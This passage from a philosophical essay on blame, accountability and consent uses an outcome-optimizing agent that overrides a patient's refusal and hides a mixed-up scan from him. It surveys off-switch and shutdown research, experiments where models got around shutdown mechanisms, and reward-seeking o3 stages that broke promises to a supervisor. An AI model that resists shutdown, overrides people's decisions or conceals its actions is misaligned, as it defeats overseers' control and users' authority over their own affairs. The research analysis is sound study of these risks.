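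The optimizer takes an objective attitude to everyone. It takes Bob's anger into account as it would the side effects of a drug. It also lacks what Strawson calls self-reactive attitudes, such as feeling bound, compunction and guilt. He says we tend to see a person wholly without these as someone to control, and to that extent not as a member of the moral community. Once Bob understood what had operated on him, he might wonder how to restrain it instead of resenting it.

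Strawson's official subject was whether blame makes sense if determinism is true. His "optimists" say it does, because blame and punishment are useful for regulating behavior. His "pessimists" reply that usefulness is "not even the right sort of basis" for these practices as we understand them. Darwall relies on this phrase when he credits Strawson with the idea that value is the wrong kind of reason for holding people accountable.

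Miller points out that Strawson gives these words to the pessimist rather than speaking for himself. Strawson was trying to reconcile the pessimists and the optimists. He thought the optimists had left out something vital, the reactive attitudes that blame expresses, but he concluded that their position was the right one if radically modified. He also allowed that we may have good reason to change or drop a practice of blame or punishment if it turns out not to have the effects we believed it had. In Miller's reading, usefulness looks like the wrong kind of reason only from the participant standpoint, and may look like the right kind from the detached standpoint. Strawson later denied, in *Skepticism and Naturalism*, that there is any superior standpoint from which to choose between the two.

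This seems right about Strawson, but Miller acknowledges that it doesn't undermine Darwall's own arguments, except by removing any support they drew from Strawson's authority.

Miller also sketches a consequentialist theory that uses both standpoints. People can step back occasionally, ask which dispositions to feel guilt and to blame others would do the most good, and try to acquire them. Someone who eats meat without guilt, for example, might watch animal-rights videos until she starts to feel guilty about it. Once she has the disposition, she sees certain acts as wrong and certain complaints as justified, and she reasons from those judgments. On this theory, an act is wrong if a person with the best dispositions would tend to feel guilty about doing it and blame others for doing it. Miller thinks he avoids Darwall's objection because people who step back never conclude that anyone has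 authority, only that they have reason to become people who believe that someone does.

Someone who moved between the standpoints in this way could apologize to Bob and mean it. She would believe that she had wronged him, and she would reflect only at calmer moments that it is useful for her to believe this. It is unclear whether the belief would survive much reflection of that sort.

An agent that never leaves the outside view gains much less. It can work out which feelings of guilt it would be best for people to have, and encourage those feelings. It can conclude that things would go better if Bob blamed it, but these conclusions don't make it feel guilty. If it changed itself so that it did feel guilty, and so that Bob's complaint sometimes determined what it had to do, it would no longer be an outcome-optimizer, just as the clinic director stopped being one when she bound herself to honor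 refusals.

Strawson says that people can't keep up the objective attitude for long, because they are human. A person who tried to be an outcome-optimizer would probably fail, and find herself resenting people and apologizing to them. This gives no reason to expect the same of an agent that isn't human.

### Blame that looks forward

Other consequentialists explain blame by what it achieves. J. J. C. Smart thinks it makes sense to scold a boy who skipped his homework out of laziness, but not one who found it too hard, because scolding can correct only laziness. Manuel Vargas thinks the practice of praise and blame as a whole is justified because it makes people better over time at noticing moral considerations and responding to them. McGeer (2014) describes Strawson's position as avowedly consequentialist too.

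Smart's version fits an outcome-optimizer very well. Overriding Bob was worth 4 more than honoring his refusal. Suppose that the hospital, if it finds out, will suspend the optimizer for a month, which will cost other patients 10 units of good. If *d* is the chance that the hospital finds out, the optimizer leaves Bob alone when

$$10d > 4, \quad \text{that is, when } d > 0.4$$

The threat works as long as somebody is watching closely enough. The optimizer treats it as one more consequence to weigh, as a driver treats the cost of a parking ticket.

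Vargas's version requires more of the agent, which has to become responsive to considerations it used to miss. The optimizer can learn something from Bob's anger, such as how much he minds being overruled. But his anger can't get the optimizer to recognize a new kind of reason without also changing what kind of agent the optimizer is.

Holding an agent to account can mean sanctioning it, which we can do even to a dog. It can also mean treating the agent as answerable, which requires it to give its reasons to somebody entitled to ask for them and judge them. The optimizer could give Bob an unusually thorough answer, but it would choose the answer for its effects. If Bob found the answer unacceptable, the optimizer would take this as evidence that he was still upset and might try a different one.

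Holding oneself to account is different again, because nobody else needs to be present. A person who does this judges her own conduct by what others could rightly demand of her, and may admit to something nobody would have discovered. The optimizer, however, keeps quiet about the mixed-up scan if Bob would never otherwise learn of it and telling him would only distress him.

Darwall, following Gary Watson, holds that a demand makes sense only if its hearer can act on it as a demand. The optimizer can't, so Bob seems to be addressing the wrong sort of thing when he tells it that it had no right to touch him. This condition troubled Watson himself, because it threatens to exempt from blame people who do terrible things and are unresponsive to moral appeals.

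A weaker condition would require only that the hearer understand the demand. The optimizer meets this condition, since it knows what Bob means and what would count as complying. The weaker condition also seems closer to how we treat ruthless adults, whom we go on blaming long after we have stopped expecting blame to affect them. But Darwall needs the stronger condition, because under the weaker one a demand would no longer presuppose that its hearer could act on anything except outcomes.

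He does allow an exception for children. Adults sometimes treat a small child as having a standing that she doesn't have yet, because this can help her acquire it. Strawson says something similar about parents, whose rehearsals of blame and gratitude gradually become real blame and gratitude. So a demand can have a point before its hearer can act on it as a demand. Bob would have this kind of reason to keep making demands of the optimizer if they might gradually turn it into an agent that could respond to them.

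### Whom people trust

Psychologists have studied the related question of how people view those who reason like utilitarians. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) asked people to judge characters who had considered whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. One character said that it is better to save five lives than one, and another said that killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences. Participants rated the character who refused to push as more trustworthy, and they also trusted such people more in an economic game. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report that the same pattern has since appeared in work by several independent groups, in a preregistered replication and in a study in 22 countries.

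Why people distrust utilitarians is less settled. In the 2016 experiments, people distrusted a utilitarian less if he said he had found the decision very difficult. They also preferred a character who considered what others wanted, even when this meant breaking a moral norm, to one who always followed the rules. This suggests they cared more about respect for other people than about predictability. But Turpin and colleagues (2021) found that people no longer judged utilitarians differently from non-utilitarians when the utilitarians seemed more predictable.

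Myers and Everett ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants in all to test whether the pattern extends to artificial advisers. The first used 1,008 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read about two advisers, either both human or both artificial. One adviser recommended killing one person to save several, and the other advised against it. In some dilemmas the death was the means of saving the others, as when people hiding from soldiers can stay hidden only by smothering a crying baby. In others the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with several people into a room with one.

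Participants trusted artificial advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice. They trusted utilitarian advisers less when the death was a means, but more when it was a side effect, a case in which 70 percent of participants favored the sacrifice themselves. When Myers and Everett controlled for agreement with the advice, participants trusted utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of case. But agreement predicted trust much more strongly than the kind of advice did, with standardized coefficients of 0.48 and 0.58 compared with 0.09. Even participants who agreed with an artificial adviser expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser.

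The evidence is mixed. Young and Monroe (2019) found that people trusted drivers, human or automated, more if they made the utilitarian choice in a side-effect case. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which, when the stakes were high, people credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency, particularly if it gave a utilitarian recommendation.

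Myers and Everett measured trust with a single question about an adviser in an imaginary emergency, which differs from a patient's trust in a doctor who can overrule him. The experiments also can't show whether people were responding to an agent's recognition of claims. The non-utilitarian advisers said that killing is wrong and that the duty not to kill applies even when killing has good consequences. A man who avoids stepping on other people's feet because of a rule, but denies that anyone can demand this of him, could say the same. The character who attended to others' wishes comes closer to recognizing claims, but so do the guests at Thompson's wedding, who watch the bride for signs of despair but give her no say.

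Myers and Everett also cite evidence that people give non-utilitarian answers strategically, to seem warmer and more moral. An outcome-optimizer that needed its patients' trust would have the same reason to give such answers and to offer Bob a carefully worded apology.

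## Artificial agents that maximize expected value

Researchers who study how to keep control of artificial agents have worked out in some detail how an agent that optimizes outcomes would respond to a person's refusal, which their models usually represent as pressing an off switch. A machine with almost any goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to keep people away from that switch, since it can't achieve the goal once someone has turned it off.

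### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the plan is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and that switching off is worth 0. Acting without asking is then worth 6 − 4 = 2. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth

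$$0.6 \times 10(1 - e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e$$

The robot waits for her answer if *e* is below 0.4. If it becomes 95 percent sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it waits only if *e* is below 0.05. With stakes like these, the robot waits exactly when she is less likely to be wrong than it is. That is a sensible rule for choosing between two guesses, but it lets her decide only while she is the better guesser.

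Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human never errs, the robot can't lose by waiting for her answer. It strictly gains if it thinks the plan could be good or bad, however confident it is in either. The proof depends on her answer carrying information about the plan. If lightning were as likely to strike the switch during a good plan as during a bad one, the robot would gain nothing by leaving the switch exposed. It would likewise gain nothing by waiting for an answer from a patient known to refuse every operation on principle, because her refusal wouldn't indicate whether the operation was good.

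They also derive a formula for a human who sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the plan's value *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here *π*′(*U*) measures how sharply her chance of approving rises as the plan gets better, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how responsive she is to what is good for her. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random.

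Their example of a human who shouldn't have the last word is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. It would be irresponsible to show her a big red off switch. Few people would disagree, but in the model, this follows only because toddlers make mistakes. An adult who made as many mistakes about her own affairs would lose her switch too, so the model can't distinguish Carl, who lacks the capacity to decide, from Bob, who has it and may be deciding badly.

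Designers could keep the robot deferential by making it less sure of itself, but an underconfident robot is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of options it has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their model is limited because the robot can learn about the plan only from the human. A robot with another source of information, as Bob's doctor had in the new scan, might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide.

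### Hearing a refusal and ignoring it

Even a small chance of a misleading answer can be enough to stop the machine from asking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as it knows, the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, all equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40. Asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preferences. A misleading answer 1.2 percent of the time would eliminate that gain of 0.5. People mishear each other, and deceive others and themselves about what they want, more often than that.

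Neth also separates deferring from learning. An agent that defers gives up the option of going ahead after a "no", whereas an agent that only wants to learn keeps it. Suppose the robot in the first example is 95 percent sure of its plan, the human errs a tenth of the time, and she says no. The probability that the plan is good is still

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} \approx 0.68$$

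so going ahead is worth about 3.6. Her refusal has taken more than half the value off the plan, and the robot carries it out anyway.

Neth points out that the proof that information never hurts assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, or isn't sure it will reason properly, can sometimes do better by its own standards if it doesn't hear the answer.

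One could reply that the assistant ought to book the hotel if it has good grounds to think Alice's "no" is a mistake. Neth grants that this looks acceptable when the assistant starts from reasonable beliefs about her. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human values correctly, and specifying the right starting beliefs about them is presumably just as hard. A simpler objection, which applies even if the assistant is right, is that the holiday is Alice's.

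### Private information

A perfectly rational human may not get the last word either if the machine knows something she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a woman who wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether its code is of the legacy or the modern type, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

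| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should say no on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and yes on version 2.0, where it is 2. The average over both versions is then 1. But the assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking, where the worst payoff is −1, and asking only about modern code. She still says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

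A woman who cared only about these payoffs would agree to this arrangement in advance. If she did agree, the assistant would wrong nobody by running legacy code. But the model can't represent whether she agreed, because the payoffs are the same either way.

Garber and colleagues prove that trying to restore her control by telling her more or telling the assistant less can make the assistant defer less often. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can have the same effect. In the extreme cases, where she knows everything the assistant knows or it can pass on everything it has observed, she can safely make every decision.

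### Making an instruction binding

Designers could try to build deference into the machine instead of hoping that its uncertainty will produce it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will usually prefer one state of the button to the other. Rob's motive to manage Fatima's refusals looks like an ordinary case of this.

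Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose a two-part repair. First, the value of shutting down must depend on what the human has said, so that "shut down" makes shutting down better and "stay on" makes staying on better. Second, obedience must take strict priority over other goals, because a valuable enough task can outweigh any finite bonus for obeying. This is much like giving an absolute duty infinite weight, and it has the same problem with tiny risks, though the problem is less serious if the priority covers only instructions already given.

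Their other result matters more for claims. Suppose a woman can't rank a job abroad against living near her mother. If someone makes her choose, she may pick the job on Monday and her mother on Thursday. Benavoli and colleagues show that a machine that assumes she can rank the two will treat the reversal as irrational, and may then have less reason to defer to her. It would discount her judgment on the kind of decision that most people think is hers to make.

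### How close present systems come

None of this directly describes language models. Developers train them to predict human text, then typically ask people which of two answers they prefer and adjust the models to give answers more like the preferred ones. Neth notes that nothing in their design obviously corresponds to a rule like maximizing expected utility, and nobody has shown that the training turns them into agents that only optimize outcomes.

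Their behavior doesn't settle the matter. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, as the theory predicts. But most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is meant to take precedence, than when it was in the user's message. It is hard to see why an agent that aims only to complete its task would respond differently depending on where the instruction was.

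Reinforcement learning provides better evidence about what training can do. An automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but the model answers 4 because a stray block of text suggests that a grader rewards even numbers.

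The two tendencies look identical when the grader rewards what the developers want. To separate them, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward one style of code while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. The more the copies differ, with each favoring the style it learned graders reward, the more the model is seeking reward. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt wouldn't work as well, because a capable model may suspect a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

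They applied this to successive stages of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. On coding style, the later stages sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, while the model's preferences among other authorities changed comparatively little. Another test has more to do with claims. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the rates at which it broke the promise:

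| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later model keeps its promise nine times in ten when it believes that honesty is advantageous. It conforms to the supervisor's claim in those cases, but the results in the other column make it very doubtful that it does so because of the claim, though someone who saw only the cases where it conforms might think it unusually scrupulous.

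These results come from versions of o3 without safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as behavior that can vary with context, and a model can be sensitive to its grader without maximizing anything. Still, training meant to improve task performance seems to have made this model less focused on the people it was working for, and nobody had to give it that goal explicitly.

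### Claims in place of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people it affects, rather than try to satisfy preferences. This approach accommodates claims better than preference satisfaction does, because roles come with directed duties. A surgeon, for example, has duties to her patients that go beyond predicting what they would like.

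In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) presents an account, developed with Keeling, of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They reject two popular goals for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They consider both incomplete as guidance. They also think both have the wrong kind of justification, because neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's operation to the people it affects. They think the right principles are those that fair processes produce.

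The complaint about justification resembles Darwall's, but it applies first to developers. A company could owe the public a justification for its system's principles, provide one, and implement the principles by having the system optimize outcomes under a suitable ranking. People's claims would then have shaped the system, even though it recognized none of them. That may be good enough for many purposes, and it is certainly easier to check than whether the system recognizes claims.

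The most worked-out proposal of this family is resource-rational contractualism. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, would have AI systems do what the affected people would agree to under ideal conditions. Finding that out is expensive, so a system chooses among cheaper substitutes. It can arrange an actual negotiation, simulate one, ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way, or apply a rule left over from earlier cases. In their formal version it picks the method *m* that maximizes

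$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\prod_i \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\Bigr]$$

where Δ*u*ᵢ is what person *i* gains from the resulting arrangement *x*ₘ, compared with not cooperating, and *C* is the cost of using the method.

Multiplying the gains protects individuals in a way that adding them doesn't. If an arrangement gives two people 5 each, the product is 25. If it gives one of them 11 and the other 1, the total rises from 10 to 12 but the product falls to 11. If either person gains nothing, the product is zero, so no benefit to the neighbours could make up for leaving Fatima with no gain.

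Whether this protects her claim depends on how the system measures her gain. Levine and colleagues allow either preferences or welfare. If the system measures welfare, hiding her keys may count as a gain for her, so Rob could propose it as a fair bargain. Even if it measures preferences, the formula treats asking her as just another method, and one that uses more resources. If simulating her answer takes 1 unit of resources and asking her takes 3, a system that expects the same answer either way will simulate. The ideal contract is one that people freely opt into, but the substitutes replace their agreement with a forecast of it, and a forecast of Bob's consent didn't give his doctor permission. Levine and colleagues do say that actual bargaining becomes crucial in novel situations with many parties, but a person's decision about her own body isn't novel and usually doesn't involve many parties.

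Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest modifying the theory to center on impartial deliberation. This would help with a familiar weakness of bargaining, that people who lose less by walking away get better terms. It would help less with consent, because an impartial deliberator can still be someone other than Bob.

### Whether rule-following machines are safer

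D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, doubts that an AI that obeys moral rules would be safer than one that maximizes value. Many deontologists hold that harming people is much worse than failing to benefit them. Creating a person exposes her to pain as well as pleasure, and the pleasure may not be much greater. An AI that gave harm this extra weight could therefore conclude that having children is wrong.

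A machine that considered it wrong to create new lives might do nothing worse than refuse to help create them. But if it expected people to use it to create vast numbers of lives, and its rule was to minimize its own violations over time, it might disable humanity now to avoid committing more wrongs later. Its reasoning would be like that of Kamm's poisoner, who has poisoned five people and can reduce his total number of murders by killing a sixth person to save them. Even a machine forbidden to commit any wrong along the way could try, perhaps very effectively, to persuade us to go extinct.

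D'Alessandro argues that whether contractualism protects us from extinction depends largely on whose rejections the machine counts as reasonable. Few people would agree to principles that require human extinction, but a machine that is certain of its principles and believes they imply we should stop having children may dismiss everyone's dissent as irrational. Designers also can't easily make an arbitrary theory safe by adding absolute prohibitions, because these run into the same trouble with risk. A ban that applies only above some threshold of risk gives no way to tell which of two forbidden acts is less bad.

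The machines in these examples resemble Darwall's man who avoids stepping on people's feet out of respect for a rule. They have strict principles but give our objections no weight. A machine that recognized claims could be just as dangerous. One argument D'Alessandro discusses starts from the claim of future people not to suffer serious harm without their consent, and a dangerous machine could take that claim seriously. Recognizing claims makes a machine safer only if it is right about who holds which claims and accepts that it has no authority to settle some questions, including whether humanity continues.

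### What developers ask for and what models do

AI developers address user autonomy in the documents that guide their models. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks them to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives. When a user wants help with something legal that endangers only that user, Claude should weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks the assistant to point out, without preaching, when a request seems to conflict with the user's longer-term goals, and to accept that the final decision is the user's.

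If Fatima asked either company's model to plan her evening, it should probably mention earplugs and then help her, though the reasoning differs a little. Anthropic weighs welfare against autonomy and gives autonomy extra weight, which makes her will substantially decisive, in Groll's terms. OpenAI calls the decision hers, which comes closer to making her will structurally decisive. This difference is easy to overstate, because Anthropic also speaks of a right and OpenAI limits the user's authority by other rules. A chatbot that declines to help also isn't overriding anyone, just as a surgeon who declines to operate isn't. The difference will matter more for agents that can cancel a booking or lock an account.

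In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much 25 language models support human agency. They used other language models to write 3,000 test requests and to score the responses on six kinds of behavior, and compared some of the scores with the judgments of 468 people. Support was generally low to moderate. Anthropic's models supported human agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation.

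That last category is closest to Fatima's case. A simulated user states an odd value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and must choose between honoring it and some ordinary benefit like money. A model scores well if it works with the value and badly if it steers the user toward the money. A model that steers the user may be acting for the user's good, like Rob.

Other parts of the benchmark measure something different from respect for claims. In one, a user asks the model to make an important life decision for him and gives reasons such as stress. The model scores well if it hands the decision back. Handing it back may well be good for him, but he was trying to authorize the model to decide, and it declined for the sake of his agency. In another, the model scores badly if it agrees to be the user's companion. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some users would prefer models with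 lower scores. They define agency as a capacity to shape one's future, and a paternalist could care about that capacity as much as anyone.

### Apologizing and answering for what it did

Chatbots apologize constantly, and some researchers have tried to make these apologies more meaningful. In a 2023 paper on what they call AI apology, Harland and colleagues proposed an agent that acknowledges unwanted behavior, explains it, states an intention to improve, and then adapts. This is better than a stock phrase, but Jack, in Helmreich's example, does about as much without apologizing to Jill.

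A lack of memory may be a more practical obstacle for a machine than a lack of emotion. If a model keeps no memory of its conversation with Bob, and training hasn't changed it since, it won't recognize him tomorrow, so he can't very well hold it to its apology. Memory would remove this obstacle, but it wouldn't show that the machine acted on what it owed him.

If the machine can't answer to Bob, someone else may have to. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't predict or control what they will do and so can't fairly be blamed. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, adding that we can't hold the machine responsible because we can't punish it. The gap seems narrower in Bob's case. He had a claim against the hospital, as well as against whatever operated on him, not to be cut open. A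 hospital that lets an unpredictable machine operate on people who have refused can answer for that decision, and it can apologize, pay compensation and change its practice. But it can't apologize on behalf of the machine if the machine was never able to owe him anything.

Bob might still want to know why the machine itself said "I'm sorry". He can't learn this from the wording, because a reward-seeking model will produce whatever apology it believes graders prefer. Højmark and colleagues' method could be more informative. Researchers could lead one copy of the model to believe that graders reward admitting a mixed-up scan, and another copy to believe that graders reward reassuring the patient. They could then check whether both copies tell the patient about the scan.

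## Whether rational agency requires recognizing claims

Tests like these would be unnecessary if a machine could not be rational without recognizing other people's claims. Some philosophers in Kant's tradition think that being an agent commits one to respecting other agents. If they are right, an outcome-optimizer that ignores Bob's refusal is making a mistake by its own standards, and a sufficiently rational one might notice the mistake.

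### Intelligence and final goals

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect the opposite. The best-known statement of their view is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. This machine could become very good at predicting who might try to stop it without coming to care about them for their own sake.

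Bostrom allows minor exceptions. A very simple machine couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a machine whose urgent goal was to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal.

David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. If so, a machine could learn every truth about what is good and still not be moved to act on it. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view, however. Even if some beliefs can motivate, a strong enough standing desire might override them, or a very intelligent machine might never acquire them.

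Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in any richer sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom can agree and still consider the man intelligent, because he could plan brilliantly. Similarly, there may be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent, but a highly intelligent agent could lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

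Constitutivists hold that some norms or ends bind every agent because being an agent involves them. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, compares agency to chess, which you aren't playing unless you are trying to checkmate your opponent. If respect for others is part of agency in a similar way, there are some goals a rational agent can't have. This contradicts the orthogonality thesis only if anything skilled at planning must also have the other features of agency.

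### The naive practical reasoner

Darwall agrees with Kant on much, but he denies that agency by itself leads to morality. His argument uses a character he calls the naive practical reasoner, who embodies the Moorean picture of action. Korsgaard (2007) describes this character in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* before giving her criticism. The naive reasoner wants certain things for their own sake, but he doesn't think that wanting them gives him a reason to pursue them. He treats his desires as perceptions of value, much as he treats his eyesight as a source of information about his surroundings. He then acts to bring about the valuable states of affairs he thinks he has perceived.

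Darwall finds nothing incoherent in an agent that recognizes only value-based reasons. Such an agent can deliberate and follow a norm that it takes to be valid for any rational agent, without outside causes disrupting its thinking. In these respects it is as free as someone working out what to believe. But it lacks what Kant called autonomy, a will that is itself a source of reasons. If such an agent is possible, acting for reasons doesn't require autonomy, and an argument that starts from agency alone can't establish the moral law. Darwall thinks we discover our autonomy only by making demands of each other and responding to them.

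### Reasons without a source

Korsgaard thinks we discover our authority over ourselves as soon as we deliberate. When I notice that something tempts me to act, I can ask whether it is a reason to act. If I decide it is, I adopt a law for my own conduct, and if I decide it isn't, I forbid myself to act on it. Either way, I act on my own authority and have to answer to myself. She compares this to having a second-personal voice within, and she holds that all reasons get their authority from the authority minds have over themselves and each other.

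Korsgaard doubts that the naive reasoner is coherent. His reasons come from states of the world and seem to have authority over his mind, and she asks where that authority could come from. Darwall rejects Moore's idea that the world simply ought to be a certain way, because an "ought" can apply only to something that norms can guide. He suggests instead that a state of affairs is worth bringing about if a desire for it is warranted. Korsgaard replies that if "worth bringing about" only means there is a reason to bring it about, the warranted desire explains very little. She also asks what this second kind of normativity is, if it doesn't come from the mind's authority over itself. She admits that her preference for a single kind may be "undue theoretical tidiness".

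A believer in value could answer that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that her opponent's stops at the mind's authority over itself. The opponent thinks this is a better place to stop, since nobody can deliberate without exercising that authority. But someone who can't help relying on his memory may still have a bad memory. Similarly, we might be unable to avoid treating ourselves as lawgivers and still not be the source of all reasons. The two sides seem about equally strong on this point.

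Korsgaard's more important objection is that a will that simply accepted reasons of this kind would be directed by something alien to it, so it would not be governing itself. Darwall answers that the naive reasoner makes the norm "bring about the best outcomes" his own by accepting it. Korsgaard then asks what it is to accept a norm as binding on every rational agent, and answers with Kant's argument. Suppose someone tells you to keep your promises because God wills it. This binds you only if you must do what God wills, and if that depends on a further command, the same question arises about that command. If anything binds unconditionally, the series has to end with a principle that is a law in itself. Kant thought that a principle's content could never make it such a law, since we would then need some additional motive to follow it, such as fear of punishment. He concluded that its form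 must make it a law, and therefore that an unconditional law must be one we have to will as a law for everyone. This is his categorical imperative, so an agent who thinks that a consequentialist norm binds unconditionally has to show that it meets this test.

If the argument works, it puts a heavy burden of proof on the naive reasoner, but it doesn't show that he can't meet it. Korsgaard claims only that it sets the terms of the debate. The naive reasoner might well reply that he wills that everybody bring about the best outcomes, and try to show that he must will this. If he succeeded, he would be governing himself by Korsgaard's standard and would still work out the results to decide whether to hide Fatima's keys.

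The argument also applies only to agents who think their norm binds everyone. The sand-counter needn't think that anyone, itself included, has reason to count sand. Korsgaard could say that such a machine has no will and is merely the effect of alien causes. That description may be right, but such a machine is still possible.

Kant gives the example of a man whose prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against someone honorable. The man may not know whether he would refuse, but he knows that he could. In Korsgaard's reading, each of us knows when deliberating that we can bring ourselves to do what we think we ought, even against our strongest desire. This seems true of people. But an outcome-optimizer in the man's place would know only that it would refuse if refusing had the best outcome, so the example can't show that every possible agent has the power Kant describes.

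Korsgaard also concedes that reflection on my own will shows only that I owe it to myself to treat you in a certain way. She thinks we need Darwall's second-personal reasons to show that I owe it to you. If Rob followed her argument this far, he would leave the keys alone and hold himself to account if he didn't, but his position would be like that of the husband in Nowheresville, who owes his fidelity to God rather than to his wife.

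### What a demand presupposes

Darwall's own route to morality starts from what people do when they give orders or make complaints. In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, Darwall says that anyone who takes up this standpoint at all is committed to the equal authority of free and rational agents to make claims on each other. Korsgaard summarizes the argument from his book, and with a sergeant and a private it goes roughly like this:

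1. The sergeant orders the private to fall in, and expects him to treat the order as a reason.
2. She therefore supposes that she has the authority to give it.
3. She also supposes that he can obey because he accepts the order, and not merely because he is afraid of her.
4. To obey in this way, he has to be able to require it of himself, from a point of view they share and from which both can see that the order is a reason for someone in his place.
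5. So she addresses him as a person who happens to be a soldier under her command, and to that extent as her equal.
6. She may therefore demand only what he could reasonably require of himself, consistently with his dignity as a free and rational being.

Under this conclusion, the sergeant keeps her military authority, but she and the soldier she commands also have a more basic authority as members of the moral community. If the argument works, it applies to every kind of demand, so even a slave-owner who gives orders to his slaves is committed to their equality with him.

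Step 5 is doubtful. Korsgaard imagines a naive commander and soldier who both believe that the world gives inferiors a reason to obey superiors. They think that rank warrants command, submission and accountability. The commander can then expect the soldier to obey willingly, on grounds they both accept, without either thinking that people are equals. Darwall may reply that the value of an arrangement doesn't in general entitle anyone to make demands. But the commander and soldier think that the fact of rank does, and for Darwall's reply to work, something in the act of commanding would have to show that they are wrong. Korsgaard thinks Darwall can show this only with the Kantian account of self-government that he rejects.

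The argument still has some force against people who resent what others do to them. A man who complains that his neighbor had no right to take his ladder will find it hard to explain why the neighbor would have no such complaint if he took the neighbor's ladder. He could say that he outranks his neighbor, but most people who make such complaints don't believe that.

### Threats, bargains and imitation demands

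Darwall's argument rests on what an agent presupposes in making a demand, so it doesn't apply to an agent that never makes one. The naive reasoner could live among people for years without demanding anything of them, helping them when that is best and avoiding them when it isn't.

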